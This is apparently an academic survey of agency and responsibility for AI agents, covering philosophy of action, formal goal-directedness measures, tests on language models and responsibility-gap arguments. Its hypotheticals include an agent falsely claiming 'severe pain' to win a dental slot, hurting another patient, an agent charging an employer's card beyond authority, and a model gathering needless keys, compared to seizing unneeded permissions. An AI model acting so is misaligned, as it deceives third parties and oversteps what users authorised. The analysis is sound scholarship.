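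Comet itself makes a poor proxy. The user has authorised an order, but not every means of placing it. Mateescu (2026), in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, argues that legitimate authority can't come from passive use of a system or broad acceptance of a platform's terms, and a card saved in a browser is even weaker evidence of permission. The shop hasn't accepted a representative either, because Comet sends the same identifying label as Chrome and the order arrives under the customer's own login. The most serious obstacle is that a proxy must accept the role and act intentionally in it. *Proxy Responsibility* likewise treats proxy agency as a genuine form of agency, based on autonomous decisions.

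Ludwig's verdict on the investor still holds, because it doesn't depend on the broker being a person. Someone who puts a coin in a machine that dispenses sweets at random intentionally buys a sweet. If a lime one drops out, they have bought a lime sweet, but not intentionally. The user can likewise be the buyer whether Comet is a proxy or a machine.

Johnson and Powers (2009), in *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, are less strict about what can stand in for a person. They compare a computer program that works for a user to a stockbroker or lawyer, who pursues a client's interests within the limits of a role. The program likewise works toward what the user wants, relies on information from the user and has to stay within constraints. One difference they point out is that a human representative often has a duty to find out what she needs to know and keep it up to date, whereas the information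 a program has depends on how it was built and on its user.

Clients can sue human representatives who fall below standards of diligence or exceed their authority, and Johnson and Powers suggest developing such standards for computer agents, perhaps before anyone uses the agents. A standard of authority might restrict Comet to cards in the user's name, and a standard of diligence might require it to check the name. This proposal is more practical than anything in Davidson, but it doesn't settle who has acted when the software breaks a standard, whereas a broker who breaks one can at least be asked to explain why.

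### Several contributors to one action

Johnson gave a more definite answer in *Computer systems* (2006), where she argues that computers are moral entities but not moral agents. She starts from a traditional account on which an action is outward behaviour that is caused by an internal state and affects someone who can be helped or harmed. Computers can meet these conditions, but in her view they lack the right kind of internal state, which has to be mental and include an intention that arises from the agent's freedom.

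Johnson also rejects the idea that computers are neutral objects, like stones. Her example is a landmine that kills a child years after a war. Neither the mine's designer nor the soldiers who laid it intended to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. She then considers a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in each and learns better ways of getting in. Its designer and user may not know exactly what it does. Johnson says this "makes no difference", except that they are taking a risk. She says the designer, program and user acted as one.

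This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that learning turns a program into an outsider whose acts break the chain, but it is less helpful for working out who did what. Perplexity gave Comet its misleading label and the user asked for toilet paper, and it would be strange to credit each of them equally with both. Johnson allows us to examine each contributor separately, but the claim that they acted as one does not help us decide which steps belong to whom.

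In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) distinguishes acting on one's own from acting together with a supervisor. He grants that a driverless car is a limited kind of agent. It pursues goals, follows traffic rules and operates under people who can stop or modify it, but it can't defend its conduct with reasons. He compares it to a small child. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is acting on her own. If a parent tells her to rake the leaves and supervises the work, parent and child are acting together, even if the child does nearly all the raking. Nyholm thinks the car's agency is of this collaborative kind because people set its goals.

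Who collaborates with the machine depends on who owns, supervises and updates it. Nyholm discusses two crashes from 2016. After one of its test cars hit a bus, Google accepted some responsibility and promised to update the software. After a fatal crash involving a Tesla on autopilot, Tesla said that the customer was always in control and responsible. Nyholm thinks the driver is the responsible partner when supervising the car, and that the engineers become central when they monitor and update it. Where a customer owns the car and the company keeps updating it, he suggests that the traveller sets the goal and the company determines the means. Similarly, the user of Comet decides to buy toilet paper, and the companies behind the browser and its model largely determine how Comet compares brands.

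The weak point is supervision, because a user who types the request and goes to make lunch is like a parent who hands over the rake and drives to the shops. Perplexity can change the software next week, but that doesn't help anyone supervise today's order. Nyholm accepts that a real gap in responsibility could open if people lost control of a machine altogether. A consumer browser is not out of control in that sense, though it may go unwatched for a few minutes.

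Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, agrees that such machines act under supervision but denies that they collaborate. He tests for collaboration using Bratman's account of shared intention. On this account, two people go for a walk together if each intends that the two of them walk, each intends this to happen because of both their intentions and through plans that fit together, and all of this is common knowledge. Köhler adds a version for groups with a chain of command, in which the subordinate adopts orders as parts of his own plan. A driverless car needs none of this, since it can intend to reach an address while the passenger intends to use it to get home, and neither has to intend that they go home together.

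Köhler argues instead that the machine is an instrument, even if it is also an agent. People use horses to travel and dogs to find drugs, and these animals act. Trainers have to prepare them properly and warn buyers of the dangers, and users have to take reasonable care. If something can be both an agent and an instrument, the dilemma about broken chains is much weaker. Köhler is right that Comet needn't share an intention with anyone. But Nyholm's questions about who can stop the machine and whose preferences it follows are still useful, and Köhler himself says they are the questions one would ask about an instrument. The comparison with animals is limited, because a sniffer dog isn't given an open-ended errand and a browser with saved payment cards, as an AI system can be.

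### Knowing what one is doing

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) suggests a reason to doubt that the steps are the user's actions at all. People normally know what they are doing on purpose, and why, without having to watch themselves, which Anscombe called practical knowledge. She contrasted it with observation by describing a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's basket doesn't match his list, the mistake is in his shopping, whereas a mismatch with the detective's list is a mistake in the list. A user who opens the confirmation email to find out which brand is coming learns what was bought by observation, as the detective does.

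Zhang and Varshney (2025), in *Conceptualizing Agency*, apply the idea to AI. They imagine a man who draws a robot and lets an AI tool fill in the arm. Asked why he shaded it that way, he can only say that this is how the AI rendered it. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. People do something intentionally only if they know, without observation, that they are doing it.
2. The user learns which steps Comet took by looking.
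3. So the user did not take those steps intentionally.

Even if this argument is sound, it doesn't rule out that the steps were the user's actions. The naval officer also learned by looking that he had sunk a ship, and sinking it was still his action. The first premise is also doubtful. Davidson describes a man who presses hard as he writes, trying to make ten carbon copies. He can't tell whether he is succeeding until he checks, but if all ten come out, he made them intentionally.

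Ordinary delegation raises a further problem, because people can act intentionally without knowing every detail of what they are doing or the reason for it. A manager who tells her office to hire a caterer for Friday has intentionally hired one, even if she learns which firm it is from the invoice. A builder following an architect's drawings may not know why a wall goes where it does, but he still lays it there intentionally. Zhang and Varshney explain the builder's case using the philosopher Ben Laurence's idea of epistemic deferment, which means relying on another member of a group to know the reason for what one is doing. Sailors in a storm, for example, haul on ropes without knowing the whole plan, relying on the captain to know it. Zhang and Varshney deny that anyone can defer to an AI system in this way, since they think it has no consciousness and can't really exchange reasons with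 people.

But the user is in the position of the captain, who knows that the ship is heading for harbour and doesn't need to observe every rope. The user knows that the aim is to buy toilet paper, so Comet is in the sailor's position and would have to defer. The user does, however, lose the chance to get a trustworthy explanation afterwards. A sailor can usually say why he tied a particular knot, whereas Comet's explanation of its choice of brand may not describe what produced the choice.

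Anscombe discussed a director who puts up a building he never sees, by giving orders alone. She allowed that he has practical knowledge of the work, but noted that he would have to settle everything himself. Real managers leave much open, as do people who give an AI system a three-word prompt. Their practical knowledge extends only as far as their instructions, so the manager intentionally hired a caterer but did not intentionally choose that particular one.

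Routine steps are an exception, and Davidson explains why. A man who raises his arm can't name the muscles involved, but he intends whatever movements his body needs to make to raise it. Similarly, the user intends whatever is needed to reorder, including opening the order page. But few people mean "whatever is needed" literally. A user who would accept any route through the website would not accept money from just any source, so the intention doesn't cover using the employer's card, though Perplexity would benefit if it did.

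### Where the verdicts part

The table applies each view to the three steps. Most of these writers did not discuss shopping assistants, so the entries extend what they said about other cases.

| View | Opening the order page | Picking another brand | Using the employer's card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | The user's action | The user's, but not intentional as buying that brand | The user's, but not intentional |
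| Hart and Honoré | Chain holds | Chain holds unless Comet's choice was free, voluntary and informed | Same, though a freak event might break it |
| Ludwig, if Comet could be a proxy | The user acts through Comet | The user buys it, but not intentionally that brand | Outside Comet's authority, so not the user's |
| Johnson and Powers | Within the role | Within the role, if Comet was diligent | Outside the role |
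| Johnson | User, program and designer together | Same | Same |
| Nyholm | Joint, with the user setting the end | Joint, with the companies shaping the choice | Joint, unless people have lost control |
| Köhler | The user, with an instrument | Same | Same; someone may have taken too little care |
| Anscombe | Intentional, as part of reordering | Intentional only as buying toilet paper | Not intentional |

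Nobody has much trouble with the order page. The disagreement over the brand is mostly about how to describe the action, and Davidson, Ludwig and Anscombe reach similar conclusions. The user intentionally bought toilet paper and unintentionally bought that brand. Johnson and Nyholm add that the companies had a part in it, which the others can accept.

Davidson and Ludwig disagree more about the charge to the employer's card. For Davidson, the user charged the card, because the user's typing led to the charge. For Ludwig, a proxy who goes beyond what the principal authorised isn't acting for the principal, so even a perfect proxy's unauthorised use of the card would not count as the user's. The two views are compatible if Davidson's concerns what a person brought about and Ludwig's concerns what others did in that person's name. Davidson's answer is more useful to an employer who wants to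 know how the charge came about, but an employer who wants to know whether the user meant to spend company money needs to know what the user authorised.

A confirmation screen could change the answer. If Comet had stopped at the checkout and shown the card's last four digits, a user who recognised them and pressed "confirm" would have intentionally paid with the employer's card. A user who pressed it without reading would still have approved the order, but would not have known which card was charged until the statement arrived.

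## Mathematical definitions and tests of agency

Dennett's proposal, that a system is an agent if treating it as one predicts its behavior well, is close to something a computer could calculate. Since 2018, several groups of researchers have written formulas for this idea or rival ones. They have tried most of the formulas on imaginary mice and triangles in small grids, and related measures on language models. To use any of these measures, someone must first decide which system to examine and what would count as a goal, and those decisions can change the result.

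### Goals against rules

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, set two kinds of explanation against each other. A "device" explanation is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, such as "turn right at a wall". An "agent" explanation is a goal, plus the assumption that the system mostly takes the best available step towards it. An observer considers many explanations of each kind and works out how probable each kind made the behaviour that actually occurred. If the observer starts with no preference between the two, the probability that the system is an agent is

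$$P(\text{agt}\mid y_{<t},x_{<t})=\frac{M_g(y_{<t}\mid x_{<t})}{M_d(y_{<t}\mid x_{<t})+M_g(y_{<t}\mid x_{<t})}$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is everything the system has done so far and $x_{<t}$ is all the input it has received. $M_g$ is the weighted average of the behaviour's probabilities under the goal explanations, and $M_d$ is the same for the rules. If the behaviour is nine times as probable under the goals as under the rules, the probability that the system is an agent is 0.9.

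The test case was a triangle moving around a maze with four balloons in it. Under the agent explanation, the triangle's goal was to reach one of the balloons. Under the device explanation, it followed a rule based only on its last move and whatever was in front of it, which still allowed about 280 trillion possible rules. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favored the device explanation by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, they favored the agent explanation by about 900 to one. They also favored the agent explanation when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was so hard to reach that even an inefficient route was good evidence of a goal.

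The result depends on which explanations the test compares. In one run the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned and went to another. The test classified it as a device when agents were assumed to keep a single goal, but overwhelmingly favored an agent when their goals could change. A triangle that followed the walls was classified as a device, but avoiding walls was not among the four goals considered, so the test could hardly have favored an agent.

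The thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "heat the room when it's cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near 20°C". For AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, Orseau and colleagues think the goal is by far the better description, even for the part that reacts to each position without searching ahead. "It wants to win" is much shorter than a list of the program's weights. On this approach, a system can count as an agent without planning.

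### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. The paper proposes this definition after raising a problem for the approach of Orseau and colleagues. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly blocks the water as well as anything could, so someone who looks only at what the rock does might conclude that blocking water is its goal. Under the paper's definition the rock is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

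Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares:

- The mouse decides to go left or right. Call the decision $D$.
- The floor is icy. The mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability $p=0.75$ and otherwise slips to the other side. Call its final position $X$.
- The cheese is on the right with probability $q=0.9$ and otherwise on the left. The mouse's utility, $U$, is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

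Going right gets the cheese with probability $pq+(1-p)(1-q)=0.70$, so a mouse that wants cheese goes right. Suppose an experimenter changes $q$ to 0.1 and gives the mouse enough trials to notice. Going right then works only 30% of the time, so the mouse should switch to going left, and it passes the test if it does.

In symbols, each variable has a mechanism, written with a tilde. $\tilde D$ is the mouse's decision rule, $\tilde X$ is how slippery the ice is, and $\tilde U$ is where the cheese tends to be. The decision rule responds to the cheese if, with the other mechanisms held fixed,

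$$P(\tilde D\mid do(\tilde U=\tilde u))\neq P(\tilde D\mid do(\tilde U=\tilde u'))$$

where $do$ means that the experimenter sets the value instead of merely observing it.

A further experiment distinguishes goals from means. The mouse also responds to changes in the ice, but it would stop doing so if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese. So its position is a means to its goal, the cheese. The same reasoning applies to the routine steps in a purchase. If Amazon put a reorder button on its front page, an assistant pursuing the order would no longer open the page of past orders.

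A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Kenton and colleagues add that the thermostat and its designers together would pass, since the designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room. For the same reason, they generally count the process that trains a program as an agent, but not the finished program, whose behaviour no longer adapts. Language models complicate this because they can adapt during a task even though their weights are fixed. If a user tells a coding agent that the project's test command now deletes files, and the agent stops running it, the agent has adapted to a change in what its actions do without being retrained.

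The method requires experimenters to be able to change the world and make the system aware of the change. The proof that it correctly identifies agents also assumes that they always choose the best option available. The number of agents it finds can depend on the level of detail. Kenton and colleagues analyse a common type of learning program in which one part picks actions and another estimates how good they are. They find two agents when they include all the variables, but only one when they include fewer. The same difficulty could arise when counting the agents in a model and its harness.

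### How much a goal improves prediction

Kenton and colleagues sort systems into agents and non-agents. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure that comes in degrees, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They start with a goal, written as a utility function $\mathcal U$ that scores outcomes. For each level of success at that goal, they construct the behaviour that achieves that level and is otherwise as random as possible, so as to assume nothing beyond the goal. They then find which of these patterns best predicts the system's actual choices, and measure how much better it does than a blind guess:

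$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal U}(\pi)=\max_{q}\ \sum_{D}\mathbb E_\pi\big[\log q(D\mid\mathbf{Pa}_D)+\log n_D\big]$$

In this formula $\pi$ is the system's actual behaviour, $q$ is any one of the constructed patterns, $\mathbf{Pa}_D$ is what the system has observed when it makes decision $D$, and $n_D$ is the number of options it has. A blind guess gives each option a probability of $1/n_D$, so adding $\log n_D$ is the same as subtracting the blind guess's score.

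Take a system that repeatedly chooses between two packs of toilet paper and picks the better one 90% of the time. Give the better pack a utility of 1 and the worse one −1. The constructed patterns then pick the better pack with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta})$, where $\beta$ is a number that says how reliably the pattern pursues the goal. The best fit has $\beta\approx1.10$, which gives exactly 90%. Its average score, in logarithms to base 2, is

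$$0.9\log_2 0.9+0.1\log_2 0.1\approx-0.47$$

A coin-flip prediction scores $\log_2 0.5=-1$. The goal therefore improves the prediction by about 0.53 bits per choice. The same calculation for other rates gives the following:

| How often it picks the better pack | Best-fitting $\beta$ | Gain over a coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 bits |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.28 bits |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.53 bits |
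| 100% | Infinite | 1 bit |
| 10% | −1.10 | 0.53 bits |

The gain can be read as evidence. Ten choices at 90% provide about 5.3 bits on average, or odds of roughly 40 to 1 in favour of the goal over chance. The system in the last row nearly always picks the worse pack, which makes it as predictable as one that nearly always picks the better one. MacDermott and colleagues suggest putting a minus sign on its score for anyone who wants to tell the two apart. Scores from different tasks aren't directly comparable, because the maximum score rises with the number of options. With 16 packs to choose from, a perfect record would score 4 bits per choice.

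One of their experiments is directly relevant to underspecified instructions. They calculated the best behaviour for a system crossing a grid beside a cliff, then widened its target from one square to four. The score for the real target fell, because hitting a bigger target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. But the system kept heading for the nearest target squares, so its behaviour was still strong evidence for the narrower goal of reaching those squares. Similarly, if a user would be happy with any of 16 packs but Comet always bought from one seller, its purchases would be good evidence for the goal of buying from that seller, which the user never had.

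### Choosing the frame

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that a system's behaviour is deterministic, meaning it involves no chance, exactly when it is the single best behaviour for some goal in some environment. Usually many such pairs of goal and environment exist, and even a broken thermostat has one. This result is close to the objection that, with enough ingenuity, anyone can find a goal to fit any behaviour. McGregor and colleagues therefore doubt that the approach Orseau and colleagues propose can, in principle, tell agents from non-agents. The theorem is less damaging to a test that fixes a short list of goals before looking at the behaviour, though someone still has to choose those goals.

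Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their best objection is that it is unclear how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and it would make the same run with any of these goals. They also imagine two mice competing for the cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. Comet is in a similar position when it shops on pages that sellers have designed to influence buyers. Their case of a mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it goes is less troubling. If every move leads to the same utility, MEG is zero however the mouse moves, which seems right.

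Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make the general case. They take four conditions for agency and argue that an observer can apply each of them only after making a choice. Together these choices make up a reference frame:

- A boundary. A person holding a stick can count as one system with the stick or as separate from it. Comet could be the model alone, the model and harness, or both of these plus the user.
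- A source of action. Whether an action starts inside the system depends on which variables the observer puts in the causal model. Kenton and colleagues say the same of their own method.
- A goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could have the goal of setting it to 20°C, so the observer needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
- Adaptation. A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, so in one sense it adapts. In another sense it doesn't, because the same input always produces the same output.

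Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have neither defined a frame mathematically nor proved their claim, but their examples are persuasive. If the claim is right, there is no neutral test of whether Comet is an agent. Anyone running a test would first have to make choices that the test couldn't justify, and in a dispute each side would prefer the choices that suited it. Perplexity might draw the boundary around the browser and the user together, so that the choice of brand came from a system that included the customer, while Amazon might draw it around the browser alone.

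Once researchers have settled on the two packs, the goal and the choices to count, the gain of 0.53 bits is a fact about the system's behaviour, not a matter of taste. Speed is also relative to a frame, but the police can measure how fast a car is going because everyone agrees to measure it against the road. There is no agreed frame for AI agents. Abel and colleagues mention the option of choosing whichever frame predicts or explains best, but they leave open whether this is defensible.

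### Tests on language models

A language model can fail at a task because it isn't pursuing the goal or because it lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by asking how much of its ability a model uses:

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\bar R_{\text{model}}-\bar R_{\text{random}}}{\bar R_{\text{full}}-\bar R_{\text{random}}}$$

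The numerator is how far the model's average result, $\bar R_{\text{model}}$, exceeds that of random choices, $\bar R_{\text{random}}$. The denominator replaces $\bar R_{\text{model}}$ with $\bar R_{\text{full}}$, the average the model would reach with full use of its abilities. As a made-up example, suppose random stacking produces a 15 cm tower, full use of the model's abilities would produce a 17 cm tower, and the model builds a 16.5 cm tower. Its score is 1.5/2, or 0.75.

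The researchers gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. The researchers estimated the model's ability by separately asking it to find the height of a single block. They ran every task 30 times with each of three, four and five blocks.

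Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, though they appeared to fall slightly short on measuring tasks. Every model took fewer measurements when finding the heights was part of a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, but continued building. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

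The number of measurements to take is itself an unspecified step, and these models tended to take too few. The tests date from March and April 2025, so they are a poor guide to how careful current models are. They also left out models that reason at length before answering, because those models often made up the environment's replies. Everitt and colleagues measured only how well models pursued the goal in the prompt, and they point out that developers may have trained the models to finish quickly. A model that scores low because it takes few measurements may be pursuing that other goal effectively.

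In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such competing influences. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, navigate grids to a target square. It did about equally well when they rotated or reflected a grid, which suggests that it was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded every time.

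They then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. When a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes, the model collected it 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from games that keys mean progress. If so, neither the researchers nor the task gave it the aim of collecting keys. An AI agent that acquires a permission it doesn't need while doing a job might be doing something similar, though a grid is very different from a real computer system.

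Behaviour alone is often not enough to determine such a system's goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why by comparing language models with dogs. We know that dogs want food, so we can infer what a dog believes about the food from where it goes. With a language model, we are unsure of both its goals and its beliefs, and different combinations of the two predict the same behaviour.

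To examine the model's beliefs directly, Arghal and colleagues trained a second program to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. It labelled about 70% of the squares correctly. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed map. Many of these mistakes may therefore have come from an inaccurate representation of the grid and not from a failure to pursue the target. But the model's moves overall fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstruction, perhaps because the reconstruction reduced imprecise information about position to a single square. Altering the internal activity at a single layer also didn't change the moves, so there is little evidence yet that the model uses the map to choose them.

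Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, took a different approach, asking whether one number for a belief could predict many answers. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: testing patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 questions. Some asked how probable something was, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. They estimated a belief, $z$, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, the prediction was

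$$\mathrm{logit}\,\Pr(a_j=1\mid z)=\alpha_j+\beta_j\,\mathrm{logit}(z)$$

where $\mathrm{logit}$ is the logarithm of the odds, $\alpha_j$ sets how strong the belief must be before the model says yes, and $\beta_j$ sets how sharply its answers change around that point.

For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. This is good evidence that capable models are consistent enough that describing them as having beliefs is useful, at least in single decisions. It is weaker evidence about their goals, because the questions usually stated what a good decision was.

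Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked the models repeatedly for a probability after each line of reasoning. About half the variation in a model's answers to a case came from differences between its lines of reasoning. Two copies of one model can therefore reach different beliefs from the same facts, which is a further reason not to treat the trained weights as the agent.

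### Where a goal came from

Suppose tests show that the goal of buying from a particular seller best predicts Comet's purchases. That goal might come from the user's past orders, a ranking rule that Perplexity wrote, an association from training, or a sentence the seller put on its page for assistants to read. MEG would be the same in all four cases, because the formula scores outcomes and doesn't include who wanted them.

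Kenton and colleagues' approach could help narrow this down. Researchers could change the user's order history while keeping everything else the same, then restore it and change the seller's page. If the purchases changed with the page but not with the history, the user would have good reason to complain. Such a result would show what the system responds to, but not who should be held responsible for the purchase. A fox's raids on a henhouse are easy to predict from what the fox wants, and the goal is surely its own, but nobody holds the fox responsible for the lost chickens.

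### An illustration with 64 purchases

Bits can also measure how much of an outcome each party settled. For example, suppose 64 purchases are possible and all are equally likely before the user types anything. Picking out one of them takes $\log_2 64=6$ bits. The user's instruction rules out all but 16, which settles $\log_2(64/16)=2$ bits. The system then picks one of the 16, which settles the remaining $\log_2 16=4$ bits.

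The system's share of the bits depends on which options are counted, so it doesn't show that the system made two-thirds of the decision. If each purchase could also arrive in any of four delivery slots, there would be 256 possibilities, and the same instruction would still settle 2 bits while the system settled 6 instead of 4. These bits also measure something different from MEG. Drawing one of the 16 packs at random settles 4 bits but has a MEG of zero.

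The number of bits also doesn't measure what is at stake. Choosing among the 16 packs takes 4 bits even if they are almost identical, while choosing between the user's own card and their employer's takes only 1. The count can't measure responsibility either, because it leaves out what people could have foreseen and prevented. A user who knows that their employer's card is saved in the browser and doesn't mention it leaves only 1 bit open, but is more careless than a user who leaves 4 bits open because they don't mind which pack arrives.

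## Arguments about responsibility when nobody chose the step

With an AI agent, harm can come from a step that nobody foresaw or chose. Suppose Ruth asks an agent to get her a dental check-up this week, then goes to lunch. The clinic has no check-ups free until next month, but it keeps a few slots for emergencies. The agent ticks "severe pain" on the booking page and gets her one of those slots on Thursday. A man with an abscess who would otherwise have had that slot has to wait until Monday, and by then he is in hospital. Ruth's request was harmless, and nobody told the agent to lie.

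### Control and knowledge

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias gave the best-known argument that nobody is responsible in some cases like this. He starts from the usual conditions of control and knowledge, under which people are responsible for an action only if they know the facts surrounding it and can decide freely between suitable alternatives.

Matthias thinks an ordinary machine's operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the user by setting out what the machine will do. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns the house down is responsible, since everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Occasionally nobody is to blame and society bears the loss, as when a rover falls into a hole while a technician on Earth is steering it through a Martian sandstorm with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive.

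His argument about learning machines runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, and they don't have enough if they can't predict what it will do.
2. The makers of a learning machine lack that control, because the machine changes its own rules after it leaves them.
3. The users often lack it too. The machine may have information they don't, work too fast for them, or act out of their sight.
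4. The machine isn't responsible either.
5. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm such machines do.

Matthias says little about the fourth premise. For the second, he imagines a lift that learns an office tower's traffic by trial and error and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will improve overall, but a system that learns this way has to make errors. For the third, he describes software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist. Requiring an expert to check every result would defeat its purpose. Matthias also thinks society won't give up such machines, so the gap will grow. He told The Irish Times (2023) that there was now "a much wider, more general responsibility crisis".

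AI agents only partly fit the second premise. The lift rewrites its rules while in service, but a language model's weights usually stay fixed during use, so a developer can test the same model thousands of times before releasing it. Still, nobody can test it on every form on the web.

A bigger weakness is the inference from "nobody could predict this error" to "nobody could control errors of this kind". Matthias dismisses statistical predictions because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will. But people are often held responsible for harm they could predict only statistically. A baker who leaves nuts off the label can't know which customer will fall ill. The developer of Ruth's agent couldn't have predicted that tick on that form, but it could have tested whether the agent makes false statements to get what a user wants. Matthias partly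 concedes this in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. List, who thinks responsibility gaps are possible, also denies that unpredictability alone excuses manufacturers and operators.

### Weapons that choose their targets

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about autonomous weapons and drew a stronger conclusion. He imagines an aircraft, directed by an advanced AI system, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has made no targeting error, and it has its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow considers who should face one here:

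- The programmers may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. If it learns and makes its own choices, blaming them would also be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
- The commanding officer accepted a risk, as an officer who fires artillery does. But a shell doesn't choose where to land, and the more the weapon really chooses, the less fair Sparrow thinks it is to blame the officer.
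- The machine could be responsible only if people could punish it. Sparrow thinks that would require it to suffer in a way that could move others to sympathy or remorse.

Sparrow argues that fighting a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths in it, so using such weapons would be wrong. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't control them but understand too little to answer for what they do.

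Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers also counts against him, because a commander who sends a child to fight seems more blameworthy than one who sends an adult. Sparrow could reply that the commander is to blame for using child soldiers, not for each killing. He thinks the relatives of a person who is killed are entitled to know who is responsible for that death and why it happened.

Sparrow's conclusion doesn't apply directly to Ruth's agent. He thought the autonomous weapons of his day were still like artillery, and his argument concerns future machines that act on ends of their own. He also demands that someone be answerable because of what armies owe their enemies. A booking service can be acceptable even if nobody deserves blame for some of its errors.

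His doubts about human approval do apply here. A pilot may have final approval over a strike and still depend on a computer to tell friend from foe. If Ruth's agent had asked her to confirm "Thursday, 10:00", she would have approved the appointment without learning how the agent got it.

### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that Matthias and Sparrow describe only one of several problems. They distinguish four gaps:

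- **Culpability.** Something wrong happens, but everyone involved has a good excuse. Ruth, the developer and the clinic might all be right that they couldn't have predicted the false answer.
- **Moral accountability.** People can't explain to one another why something happened, like a doctor who can't tell a patient how a diagnostic system reached its result. If the man in hospital asks Ruth why she claimed to be in pain, she has no reason to give him.
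- **Public accountability.** Public bodies can't explain their decisions to citizens, for instance because programmers and private contractors now make choices that case workers used to make. This gap could open if a public health service let an AI system decide which patients to see first.
- **Active responsibility.** The people who design or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. An example would be a product manager who counts completed bookings and thinks the truth of the forms is someone else's concern.

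Santoni de Sio and Mecacci stress that large organisations produce culpability gaps even without learning machines, when many people each contribute a little to a bad result. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. AI adds more contributors and makes their contributions harder to trace.

The gaps need different remedies. Ruth might learn from a log that the agent ticked the box after finding no check-ups. That would help her explain what happened, but it wouldn't make anyone culpable. Making the product manager responsible for truthful forms would help prevent the harm. The manager would also lose her excuse if the harm happened anyway, so closing the gap in active responsibility can narrow the gap in culpability.

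Some responsibility gaps may be tolerable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an argument by Simpson and Müller (2016) that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and that society accepts this if the risk to each person exposed is as low as feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that the dispute is about whether anyone can set a standard of reasonable care for AI, as engineers have for bridges. Their reply is fair, but it suggests that part of the gap is a missing standard, which regulators and engineers could supply. Once a standard exists for testing agents on forms, a developer who ignores it no longer has an excuse.

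### The wish to punish someone

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher separates compensation from punishment. The law can compensate victims without finding anyone at fault, through an insurance fund or through strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it took care. Danaher thinks punishment is harder. He argues that people who suffer harm look for someone who deserves to be punished, and that robots will cause more and more harm. Robots lack the mental capacities to deserve punishment, and their makers often won't deserve it either, because they didn't intend the harm and weren't reckless or grossly negligent. When a large team builds a robot, any remaining blame is divided among many people. The result is a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone but have no appropriate target.

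A retributivist, who thinks wrongdoers should suffer because they deserve it, could object that if nobody deserves punishment, nobody is escaping it, so there is no gap. Danaher accepts this but worries that people who still want to punish someone will settle for a scapegoat. He cites some evidence that people hold robots more responsible when the robots look human, and warns that a company could exploit this by building robots that attract the blame the company deserves.

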